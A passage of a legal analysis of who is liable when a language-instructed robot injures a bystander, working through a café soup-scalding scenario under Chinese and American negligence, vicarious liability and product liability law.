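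Under Article 3 of the opinion, courts are to require fault in all other cases unless a statute provides otherwise. The factors they are to consider include how autonomous the system is, what its developer and provider did to prevent harm, what more was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. Fang (2026), a law professor, complains in *Fastening AI's Seat Belt with Justice* that the test for fault is still hard to apply in practice.

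A language-instructed robot does not fit neatly under either of two liability rules. *Translating the Rules* (Sun, 2026) explains that physical AI products such as self-driving cars come under product liability because they can directly injure people, whereas providers of generative AI are liable only for fault because it mainly produces information. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the fault rule in December 2025, when it cleared a chatbot company over a false answer. The company had used accuracy measures that were common in the industry and had warned users that answers could be wrong (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, 2026).

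The robot maker sells a physical machine, so the product rule should apply to it. It is less clear which rule applies to the model developer. The developer could argue that it only provides a generative AI service and that it took the usual precautions, as the chatbot company did. But Sun justifies the more lenient rule by saying that generative AI does not directly cause bodily harm, which poorly describes a model whose output moves a robot's arm. No Chinese court seems to have ruled on this yet.

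Developers that give their models away may have another argument. According to People's Court Daily's *People-Centred, AI for Good* (2026), courts can excuse those who offer code modules free and open-source and have disclosed the modules' functions and safety risks. This provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it is doubtful whether it would protect anyone whose model had injured a person. People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No Exemption Card* (2026) reports that the judges who reviewed the draft wanted courts to curb the profit motive of AI companies and make them take more responsibility for safety.

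Sun argues that courts deciding whether an AI product is defective should weigh its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and the user's degree of control. Warnings can matter a great deal too. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a case in which a court in Taizhou held that a car's automatic braking system was not defective, even though it failed to detect certain targets, because the manual clearly disclosed this limitation. A robot maker could try the same defence by warning in the manual that the robot may not notice small children. This seems much weaker against a child's family than against the car's owner, because the child never had a chance to read the manual or decide against using the robot. The warning might still help the maker shift blame to a café that read it and ignored it.

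### Getting the robot's data

Zheng Fei, a law professor in Beijing, told Zhao and Wang that companies hold the robots' logs and that victims struggle to get them. A bystander's phone video may show the kick but not whether the robot failed to detect the child, received a wrong command or was operating somewhere it was never meant to be. There is often no neutral investigator. After a car crash in China, the traffic police issue a report that divides responsibility, but Luo told Hu that nobody does this for robots.

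Article 17 of the court's opinion should help, because it lets a party who cannot obtain evidence for reasons outside their control ask the court to collect it. The court can also act on its own initiative when necessary. Sun adds that if the side controlling electronic data refuses to hand it over without good reason, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. This presumption could be the most useful rule in the opinion for an injured bystander. For cars, the court specifically mentioned records of driving events, as Liu (2026) reported in National Business Daily's *Last-Second Blame-Shifting Is History*.

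None of this helps if the robot kept no useful record. Zheng wants rules on preserving accident data, but the local rules adopted so far focus on tracing the machine. Hangzhou, where the robot company Unitree is based, has had a regulation since 1 May 2026, the first in the country according to *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). It encourages companies to give each robot a code and to record its production, sale, maintenance and scrapping. A draft of the regulation defined these robots broadly, as physical machines that perceive, decide and act while interacting with the real world, which would cover the robot in the café. Beijing has a platform that gives each humanoid a unique identity, according to *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

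The café visitor could use a code like this to find out who made the robot and perhaps who had serviced it, but not why the robot took the shortest path with a bowl of hot soup. The coding is also voluntary in the Hangzhou scheme, at least as Zhao and Wang quote it.

American victims are not always worse off. Starship gave the police a video from the robot that allegedly hit Perez, so at least some of the data was available outside the company early on. Video can show that the robot reversed into her, but to find out why, her lawyers will probably also need the commands it was following and any record of what its remote monitor saw.

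### The café case under Chinese law

If the café were in China, the visitor would do best to claim against the café first. The café would be liable for any carelessness in the instruction to hurry, because the employee who gave it was doing their job. It would also have to defend its precautions, and after Chaozhou it would be unwise to rely on warnings from staff. Secondary liability would not help the café much, because its own employee gave the instruction. If another customer had called out "bring that over here, quickly", the café could at least argue that a third party had caused the harm.

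The café leases its robot, but that alone would not make the leasing company liable. Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, told Zhao and Pan that a rental company is usually the main party responsible when it sends its own operator and that person makes a mistake. Here the café's staff were in charge. Zhang would hold the maker responsible for defects in design or manufacture, and for failing to explain the limits on the robot's use. If the maker never said how fast the robot could safely walk while carrying hot liquid, it would have trouble putting all the blame on the integrator for raising the walking speed.

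## When is the owner or the person who gave the instruction liable?

In the United States, as in China, a bystander who cannot prove that the robot was defective usually has to prove that someone was careless. The obvious candidates are the user who worded the instruction and the operator who put the robot among customers. Negligence law has long covered people who use machines carelessly. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes a claim against AI users as one for "careless use of pretrained systems". It is less clear what counts as careless use when the robot chooses its own movements.

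### What the speaker should have foreseen

Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, and weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against how hard it was to avoid. If the defendant is the user who instructed the robot, the evidence would be the words used, the setting and what the user knew about the robot's limits. Telling a robot to "bring the soup quickly" is harmless in an empty room, but riskier when the room is crowded at lunchtime, and riskier still if the user saw the robot clip a chair that morning.

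The café visitor would not have to show that the employee could have predicted the robot's exact path. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An expert took one of its strange moves for a mistake, but it was still playing Go, and nobody had to worry that it would flip the board. Similarly, a scald from hot soup is foreseeable even if the robot's route is not. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reports that the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch also thinks users and developers can be liable as long as the general category of harm was foreseeable. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025), a retired judge's commentary, also concludes that existing negligence principles are adequate for AI.

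Selbst is less confident, because negligence only makes sense if more care would have prevented the harm. If users cannot tell when an AI system is about to make an error, being more careful at that moment will not help. A court must then either excuse the user or make the user pay for every error, which is in effect strict liability. Selbst expects courts to excuse users, so that injured people regularly lose their cases.

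That argument was mainly about software that advises doctors and investors, and Selbst accepts that a robot's errors are easier to see. Anyone watching can tell that a car has hit something, but people often notice an error too late to prevent it. An employee who sees the robot heading for a customer may have about a second to react, roughly the time the humanoid in the Siemens tests needed just to stop. People are also bad at watching a machine they are not controlling and then suddenly taking over. Selbst thinks a court could either demand extraordinary alertness or accept what an average person can manage. The lower standard seems more realistic for a waiter with six other tables.

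Harm is also harder to foresee when a robot is general-purpose. Selbst's reassurance about categories of harm depended on AI having a single purpose, but a language-instructed robot has many. Someone who asks it to tidy the kitchen might expect a broken plate, but not an aerosol can left on a hot stove. Selbst notes that knowing a machine could do almost anything might widen what counts as foreseeable. This would help bystanders, but it could also make ordinary users responsible for accidents they could not practically have imagined.

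Abungu wants courts to relax the foreseeability requirement when an injured person sues a developer, because developers make AI unpredictable by prioritizing performance over making systems people can understand. The café employee, as a user, made no such choice, so this argument doesn't justify relaxing the requirement when the injured person sues the employee.

### Four versions of the instruction

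Suppose the employee had said, "Take the soup to the window table. Go slowly, and wait if anyone is in your way." If the robot still scalded someone, it would be very hard to call the employee careless. But if the employee already knew that the manual forbade carrying hot liquids, or that the robot had spilled some the day before, using it to carry soup would be unreasonable however carefully the instruction was worded.

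"Take this over there" is ambiguous, but people often talk that way, and companies sell these robots on the promise that they can cope with it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises the same problem with a user who tells a software agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. A human assistant would assume that the instruction carries unstated limits on how to make the money, and a user who reasonably expects a robot to infer such limits is not negligent merely for being brief. That changes if the missing detail is the dangerous one and the speaker had reason to know that the robot would not fill it in, for example because the café had trained its staff to say "hot" whenever a dish could burn someone.

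An employee who shouts "Run, and don't stop for anyone" to a robot across a crowded room is reckless, because they are ignoring a serious and obvious risk. Many states allow punitive damages for recklessness, on top of compensation. The employee would be unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the robot should have refused. The robot's maker may also be liable under product liability law if it should have foreseen such orders.

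An employee who says "Pour the soup on that man" commits battery, an intentional tort, if the robot obeys. The robot is a means of causing harm, like a thrown stone, so it matters little whether the employee could predict how it would move. Someone who says "pour the kettle now" because a child's hand is under the spout has the same intention, but a court would have to infer it from the setting because the words sound harmless. The victim may still struggle to collect damages, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended.

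Even if the instruction was bad, the visitor must still show that it made a difference. The robot might have taken the same path at the same speed without the word "quickly". Experts could get better evidence on this from a robot than from a human waiter, because they could run the same version of its software many times with and without the word. They would need the maker's cooperation or a court order.

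### Why blame settles on the nearest person

A jury will easily understand the instruction "quickly", but it will see the model's contribution as a long series of numbers, which could make the speaker look more responsible than they were. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control. A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish uses the term because the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

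Less than two weeks after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

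Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard about it only after months of investigation. An employee who watched the robot speed up and did nothing is in a weaker position than those technicians.

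Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, although the two can overlap. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that US aviation rules make pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it. But pilots have years of training and the authority to take over. In a civil claim, the victim also has a financial reason to pursue the companies behind the robot rather than a waiter. The danger of misplaced blame is probably greater in a home, where the speaker has no employer to pay the claim.

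### The operator's own duties

If nobody can reliably catch the robot's errors as they happen, the most important precautions are those a business takes when deciding whether and how to use it. A café should find out how this particular robot behaves around people before leasing it. It should also train its staff, install updates and make sure someone can stop the machine. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests that courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in the chosen use, and whether a human can override it. A robot carrying open bowls of hot soup through a crowded room could seriously burn someone, and a human is unlikely to be able to override it in time.

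American businesses must also take reasonable care to keep their premises safe for customers, which includes looking for hazards and removing them or giving adequate warning. This resembles the duty that decided the Chaozhou restaurant case. It suits an injured bystander, who can rely on ordinary evidence such as how wide the aisle was, how busy the room was, and why nobody put a lid on the soup. A lid costs very little, so the café would struggle to justify not using one. In private homes the duty can be weaker. Some states require hosts only to warn social guests about hidden dangers the host knows about, while others, including California, expect ordinary care.

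A separate rule, negligent entrustment, covers anyone who hands a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is unfit to use it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The rule would fit the robot shop in Wuhan that allegedly let a child drive a robot dog near a toddler, and a café that let drunk customers give orders to its humanoid robot. It concerns only unfit people, so a lawyer would gain nothing by arguing that the café entrusted the soup to an unfit robot. A café that picks an unsuitable machine is already negligent in the ordinary way.

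In Europe, national law governs these claims. The European Commission proposed making fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it has withdrawn the proposal. Some countries are tougher on operators than the United States is. Under French law, for example, whoever controls a thing is liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault.

### The employee who spoke, and the robot treated as an employee

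If the employee was negligent, the café is liable even if its managers did everything right. Under *respondeat superior*, employers answer for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, and telling the robot to serve soup is part of a waiter's work. An employee who used the robot to settle a private quarrel might be outside that scope. Courts call a big enough departure from the job a "frolic", and the employer is not liable for it.

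The visitor cannot recover under this rule if the employee was careful, and a robot can scald someone even after a sensible instruction in a well-run café. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) and Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) propose filling such gaps by comparing the AI system to an agent or employee. The operator would then be liable for the robot's conduct as well as the waiter's. No American court appears to have applied this idea to a robot.

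Treating the robot like an employee of the café is attractive because the café profits from the robot, decides whether to keep using it and can buy insurance. But employers are vicariously liable only for their employees' torts, so courts would need to decide what counts as a tort by a robot. They could ask whether a human waiter who moved in the same way would have been negligent. The visitor could then rely on video of the accident, without having to explain how the model works. The café would not be liable if, for example, the visitor had stepped backwards too suddenly for any waiter to react. Courts could instead impose strict liability, making the café pay for every injury the robot causes at work, but that would be a much bigger change.

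The comparison with employees is imperfect. As Kolt notes, an agent in law is someone who agrees to act for another person, and a robot cannot agree to anything. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on AI systems whose decisions nobody can interpret. A café can retrain a careless waiter but may have to wait for the developer to change a robot's model.

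In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result by comparing AI systems to independent contractors. People who hire a contractor usually choose the result and leave the method to the contractor, so they are generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Someone who gives an AI system a harmless goal is in a similar position, so Yao would look first to the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the system could do. If the system abandoned the user's goal altogether, Yao would treat this as a frolic, relieve the user of liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect. The café robot was still delivering the soup when it took the shortest path, so it was not on a frolic.

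For an ordinary speaker, this seems fairer than automatic liability. It works for the bystander only if a company can be sued in the robot's place, because a robot, unlike a real contractor, cannot be sued. It also protects the café less than the employee, because the café may have set the robot's permissions. Yao adds that users who knowingly switch a system to an autonomous mode may deserve a larger share of the blame. A café that turned off a setting requiring staff approval for hot dishes would be an example.

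Yao's main safeguard, that AI systems ask for confirmation before any high-risk step, including steps that affect third parties, works less well for robots. Yao gives the example of a software agent that agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs while its user slept. That agent could have waited until morning, but a robot in a busy café affects third parties with almost every step and would be useless if it had to ask each time. Speed limits and protected zones around people are more practical.

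### Comparisons with animals and explosives

Animals, like robots, are property that can move by themselves and surprise their owners. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that a person injured by an animal sues its owner or keeper, because the animal has no legal standing. Under the traditional American rule, owners are strictly liable for injuries caused by wild animals, but for those caused by a pet only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous. Many states have stricter statutes for dog bites. Where strict liability doesn't apply, the victim must prove negligence.

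If courts treated the robot like a tiger, the café would be liable however careful it had been. If they treated it like a dog, liability would depend on whether the café knew the robot was dangerous. The dog comparison is imperfect, though. A bite by one dog is little evidence that another is dangerous, but thousands of robots may run the same model, so an accident with one could reveal a danger in the others. The maker would probably hear about the accident, while the café might not. A software update can also change every robot's behaviour overnight. And a dog has no manufacturer for the victim to sue, which is one reason to place so much responsibility on its owner.

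Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the modern American test, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Humanoid waiters meet the second condition for now, but would stop meeting it if they became popular. It is less clear that they meet the first. Learned models do make errors that a careful user cannot prevent, but the known injuries to the public have mostly been minor, and lids, lower speeds and collision filters can reduce the danger. A court would probably not treat serving soup with a robot as abnormally dangerous, though it might if the robot were carrying molten metal through a crowd.

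### Why nobody can sue the robot

Only a legal person can be sued, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law treats as a person, such as a company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are legally objects everywhere the law has addressed the question. Idaho and Utah have also passed statutes against AI personhood. Even if the visitor could sue the robot, it would have no money to pay damages.

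One practical argument for changing this is that victims would know whom to sue if the law treated a robot rather like a company and required someone to give it a fund or an insurance policy. Mukherjee and Chang, who oppose AI personhood, describe a Roman precedent for such a fund. An enslaved person, who was not a legal person, could manage a fund and do business with it. Creditors could recover everything from a master who had ordered the transaction, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A robot's fund could similarly limit how much a badly injured bystander recovers. Compulsory insurance for operators would provide the money without making the robot a legal person.

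Alexander and colleagues make a different argument, which applies only to some advanced future systems. They think courts will issue increasingly contradictory rulings if they keep treating highly autonomous, humanlike machines as objects, for example when people want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. They distinguish a company's personhood, which the law creates, from a human's, which the law recognises because of what humans are. Their argument may matter one day, but gives little reason to make a café's leased robot a defendant now.

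The main objection is that companies could avoid liability by blaming the robot. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. In the café case, this would cover the model developer, the integrator that modified the robot and the café that used it. Defendants can still argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The café, for example, could argue that nobody could have expected the robot to do what it did. Courts will have to decide how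 different that is from arguing that the robot acted autonomously.

### The café case under American law

The claim against the employee is arguable but not strong. The employee knew that the soup was hot and told the robot to hurry, which a jury could find careless in a crowded room. But waiters routinely say such things to each other, and the employee might reasonably have assumed that the robot would still avoid people. Much depends on whether anyone had told the staff about the higher walking speed. If the café asked the integrator for that speed and didn't tell the staff, the café was responsible for most of the carelessness.

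The visitor would therefore do better to focus on the café's own decisions, while also claiming that the café is liable for the employee's conduct. The café's best defence would be to show that it had checked how the robot performed around people, followed the maker's instructions, trained its staff and covered the soup. If a jury believed this and found the employee's words reasonable, the café would owe nothing under current negligence law. The visitor would then have to seek compensation from the companies that built and modified the robot.

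## When is the robot's maker liable for a defective product?

If the café owes the visitor nothing, the most obvious company to sue next is the robot's maker, under product liability law. These claims fall under state law, and states differ on how a victim proves a defect. The analysis below takes rules that courts made for cars, earthmovers and apps and extends them to robots.

### From buyers to bystanders

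Until the 1960s, someone hurt by a defective product usually had to prove negligence or rely on a warranty. Warranty claims tended to cover only the cost of a replacement, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains, and they generally required a contract with the seller. California made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in 1963, but left open whether a bystander, who had neither bought nor used the product, could sue.

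In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a bystander injured by a defective car can sue its maker. Sandra Elmore was driving a six-week-old Rambler station wagon when sparks flew from underneath it. The car swerved across the road and hit a vehicle belonging to Anna Waters. The trial judge threw out both women's claims before the jury could decide them, and the Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and a bystander can do neither.

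A year later the California Supreme Court considered a claim against the maker of a paydozer, a large earthmoving machine, that had reversed into a worker and killed him. The court ruled that a jury could find the design defective because the machine lacked rear-view mirrors, even though the driver's blind spot was obvious. In 1976 Florida's highest court extended strict liability to bystanders in a case about a road grader that had reversed into a pedestrian. These machines are more like the café robot than a fenced factory arm is, because they moved among people and their makers had given the drivers a poor view of the people nearby.

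Most states now protect bystanders whom the maker could have foreseen, and a café robot's maker can foresee customers. *Elmore* also made the car dealer strictly liable, and Florida has applied the same rule since 1994 to businesses that lease out products. If a leasing company supplied the café's robot, the visitor may be able to sue that company too.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose bolt in one robot out of a thousand. The maker is liable for it however careful its quality control was. The café robot would have a manufacturing defect if its camera was faulty or its copy of the software was corrupted. An error in a model that all the robots share is harder to fit into this category. The visitor could argue that the maker intended the model to avoid people, so any collision departs from the design. A court would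 probably reject that argument because it would turn almost every design complaint into a manufacturing claim.

The visitor would therefore most likely allege a design defect. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation managers, asks what counts as the "design" when a robot keeps learning after it is sold. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* raises the same difficulty about chatbots. The problem is smaller if the maker freezes the model between updates, because the design is then the version running at the time of the accident. If each robot learned separately, one that had learned a dangerous behavior would differ from others of the same model, and a manufacturing defect claim might fit after all. The visitor could also challenge the maker's decision to let robots keep learning after sale, since that is a design choice too.

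A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. Stewart thinks this may be the easiest claim to bring over a home robot, because a buyer may not realise that the robot can misinterpret commands or mistake a child for an adult. He gives the example of 1X Technologies' NEO, which works on its own roughly 60–70% of the time and otherwise relies on a remote human operator.

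### Two tests for a dangerous design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. This test helps the visitor, who would not need an expert on machine learning. A jury could easily decide that an ordinary consumer would not expect a robot waiter carrying hot soup to walk into a seated customer.

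However, California limits the consumer expectations test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. If the visitor had stepped backwards into the robot's path, the jury would have to decide how fast a humanoid should be able to stop without falling over, which they couldn't judge that way. Consumer expectations of humanoids are also still forming. Advertising may raise them, but news of accidents could lower them, and it would be perverse if a maker became harder to hold liable because people had learned to fear its robots.

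Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Many states require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could practically have sold at the time. The American Law Institute adopted this requirement in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. California makes it easier for victims to win, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

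With a learned model, the alternative design could be different training data or a safeguard around the model. The collision filter that Wilkinson and colleagues tested is a strong candidate because it did not make the robot less useful. A maker could more easily defend rejecting the safety training in *ROBOSHACKLES* or the freezing rule in *Tripwire*, both of which made the robot less useful. The visitor's expert would also need to show that the alternative works on this robot, because a good result in someone else's simulator shows only that the idea is promising.

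### Comparing three safer designs for the café robot

The following figures are invented to show how to compare expected harm with the cost of delay. Suppose the robot scalds one person in every 100,000 soup deliveries, an average scald costs $40,000, and each second of delay costs the café one cent. The expected harm is then 40 cents per delivery.

| Change to the robot | Assumed effect | Cost per delivery | Harm avoided per delivery |
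|---|---|---|---|
| Moves slowly near people | 6 seconds longer, 60% fewer scalds | 6 cents | 24 cents |
| Refuses to hurry when carrying hot liquid | 10 seconds longer on one delivery in 20, 10% fewer scalds | 0.5 cents | 4 cents |
| Asks for confirmation before every delivery | 10 seconds longer, 10% fewer scalds | 10 cents | 4 cents |

Moving slowly near people prevents the most harm and easily justifies its cost. Ignoring the word "quickly" prevents less harm but costs almost nothing. On these figures, it would be worthwhile even if the maker had already slowed the robot near people. If moving slowly had already prevented 60% of the scalds that the word causes, ignoring the word would prevent another 1.6 cents of harm for half a cent.

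Asking the employee to confirm every order fails because someone who has just given an order will nearly always say yes. Asking only when someone is blocking the robot's route might pass, because it would interrupt far fewer deliveries and give the employee a reason to think.

The result depends heavily on the accident rate. If the robot scalded one person per 400,000 deliveries, the benefits of moving slowly would only just equal the costs. Nobody knows the true rate for a new robot, so the two sides would argue over test results and early incident reports. The maker would also point out that an integrator raised the walking speed. The visitor could reply that the maker should have locked the speed limit whenever the robot was carrying something hot.

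Few juries will do this arithmetic, and a company that has done it can look callous. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine a company that turns off its app's safety features by default because visible safeguards deter users. As defence lawyers, they accept that such a trade-off can be rational to an engineer, but they expect plaintiffs to show the jury internal emails and test results and argue, "They didn't have to design it this way." If the café robot's maker had tested a slower walk and dropped it because customers found it dull, that record could hurt the maker's case more than any expert testimony on neural networks.

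### Instructions the maker should have expected

Ambiguous orders and orders to hurry are foreseeable, so, as the *Holbrook* ruling suggests, the maker could not easily dismiss them as misuse.

The maker's liability is less clear when someone deliberately instructs the robot to cause harm. Courts usually blame the criminal when someone commits a crime with a product that works as designed, such as a kitchen knife. OpenAI is making a similar argument in several lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

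A robot maker would find both arguments harder to use. Its product carries out the act itself rather than supplying information for someone else to act on, and unlike a knife, it receives a description of the act beforehand. If an employee says "Pour the soup on that man", a robot that refuses is a practical alternative design, and a jury could blame the maker for not building one. But a maker that had trained its robot well to refuse harmful instructions should have a reasonable defence when someone tricks it with a disguised one, because *HazardArena* showed that the safe and dangerous versions of a task can look almost identical to a model.

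### Warnings the victim never sees

A café visitor will not have read the robot's manual, so a failure-to-warn claim depends on whether a better warning would have changed what the café did. Courts in many states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but in Florida, a user who never read the warnings generally cannot claim that omissions in them caused the injury. If the café's manager had never opened the manual, the maker could try the same argument against the visitor, although it seems unfair to make a bystander's claim depend on whether someone else read the manual.

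If the manual did forbid carrying uncovered soup, the maker would have a good defense to the warning claim but could still be liable for the design. Under the *Restatement*, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. This rule matters most to bystanders, whom the warning protects only if the café follows it.

The maker could also have the robot warn bystanders directly, by announcing "hot soup" or flashing a light, at very little cost. That would help an adult looking at a phone, but it would do much less for a toddler.

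### Is the software a product?

A humanoid robot is plainly a product, and its maker sells the software as part of it. The maker would therefore have trouble arguing that the hardware worked perfectly and the fault lay only in the software, which counts as a service. That argument is more useful to a separate model developer.

Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products, and software contains both. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026)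 describes the ruling as applying to chatbots the reasoning courts had used for social media.

Another Florida case is closer to a bystander's position. A person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. In 2022 a state trial court held that the app was a product because the claim was about a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. A robot's motor commands contain even less that resembles an idea, so the visitor should have an easier time than the *Garcia* family did showing that the claim involves a product.

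These are early rulings by trial judges. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such interim victories may give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI has since settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), and OpenAI still argues in the Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product.

### What the maker owes after the sale

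Courts normally judge a product's design as it stood when the maker sold it. That works for a lawnmower, whose design doesn't change after sale, but a robot maker may replace the model that controls the robot every few weeks. The law is not settled on which date applies if an update introduced the fault, but the sensible one would be the day the maker released the update, because that is when it put the dangerous version into use.

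A maker may have a duty to warn about a fault that existed when it sold the robot but that it discovered later. Under the *Restatement*, a seller must warn after the sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state has adopted this duty, and even where it exists, a seller generally doesn't have to recall or improve the product unless a regulator orders it to.

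Those limits made sense when a maker lost track of its machines. A robot company may be able to reach every unit overnight, so it would easily meet the conditions for a duty to warn. If it could install a fix as easily as it could send an email, only sending a warning would look unreasonable. A court that required the fix would go beyond the traditional rule, but this seems one of the easier extensions to defend.

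An update can also be evidence of a defect. Federal courts do not let a victim use a fix made after the accident to prove that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. California's state courts do allow it in strict liability cases. Even in federal court, the visitor could point to a safer version that the maker had released before the accident, though the maker would then argue that the café should have installed it.

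### Judging one movement or the whole fleet

Suppose human waiters scald one customer in every 50,000 deliveries, twice the rate assumed for the robot. It is then not obvious that the robot should count as defective because it scalds one customer.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, addressed the same problem for automated vehicles in a 2017 article. Geistfeld argued that because one driving system controls the whole fleet, courts should judge the design by the fleet's performance. If testing showed that the vehicles were at least twice as safe as human drivers, and the maker had warned about the remaining risk, the maker would not be liable when a properly working vehicle crashed. On the invented figures, the café robot would just qualify, and the visitor would lose the claim.

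In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott also gives the maker credit for a good safety record, but not as much. If a company proved that its system was safer than a person, it would face a negligence standard instead of strict liability. The court would then ask whether the machine's conduct would have been careless in a human. The visitor could still win by showing that no careful waiter would have squeezed past an occupied chair with an open bowl of soup. Once such machines became common, the court would compare the robot with a reasonable computer instead.

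Neither approach is current law. The ordinary risk-utility test compares the robot with a better robot, so a maker that could have prevented most of the scalds for six cents a delivery can't defend itself by showing that its robot is safer than human waiters. This seems right for cheap precautions. The case for judging the robot by fleet statistics is stronger when nobody can identify a fix, because every learned model will sometimes fail, and making its developer pay for each failure could keep a safer machine off the market.

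Fleet averages also suit cars better than general-purpose robots. Regulators can count crashes per million miles, but there is no obvious unit for a robot that both carries soup and mops floors. An average can also hide a higher risk to one group. A robot that rarely hurt adults but often failed to notice toddlers might still be safer on average than human waiters, and most of the reported victims in China were small children.

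### Proving what went wrong

The visitor has to prove that the defect caused the scald, but cannot rely on the model to explain why the robot took that path. If asked, the planner may generate an explanation afterward, but that explanation need not match the calculation that moved the robot.

Better evidence starts with the robot's records, which Stewart lists as the decision logs, the sensor data from the accident and the exact version of the model. With these, an expert can feed the recorded images and instruction back into the same model and check what it outputs. One replay proves little if the model chooses its movements partly at random. The recording also stops being useful once the model chooses a different movement from the one the robot made, because the cameras would then have seen something else. The expert would therefore need to simulate the café and run the scene many times.

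Suppose the robot hits the visitor in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs, but in only 60 of 1,000 when it moves slowly near people. That safeguard would have prevented 240 of the 300 collisions, or 80%. Civil courts require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so evidence that the safeguard would have prevented more than half of the collisions could meet the standard. The maker's expert would challenge the simulation, for example by arguing that the simulated visitor moved unlike a real one. Even so, the visitor would have far more evidence than the estate in *Payne* had.

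The maker is likely to hold most of this material. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a stage called discovery, and a judge can order a company to comply if it refuses. Judges usually protect trade secrets by restricting who may see them, not by keeping them out of the case. The visitor's lawyer should quickly demand that the companies preserve everything, because a routine update could replace the model and new logs could overwrite the old ones. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it, so automatic deletion the week after the accident might carry no penalty.

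Stewart expects the first serious home-robot case to resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with hard fights over company data and high costs for both sides. A victim with a minor burn may never find a lawyer willing to take such a case.

If the data is missing, the visitor can try to prove the defect from the circumstances, as the plaintiffs did in *Elmore*. Their experts could not examine the drive shaft in place because it had come off the car. They relied on a gouge in the road, the way the car swerved and a witness who saw sparks. One expert testified that nothing a driver did could make a drive shaft fall out within 2,700 miles. Nobody else had worked on the part, so a jury could infer that the car was defective when the dealer sold it.

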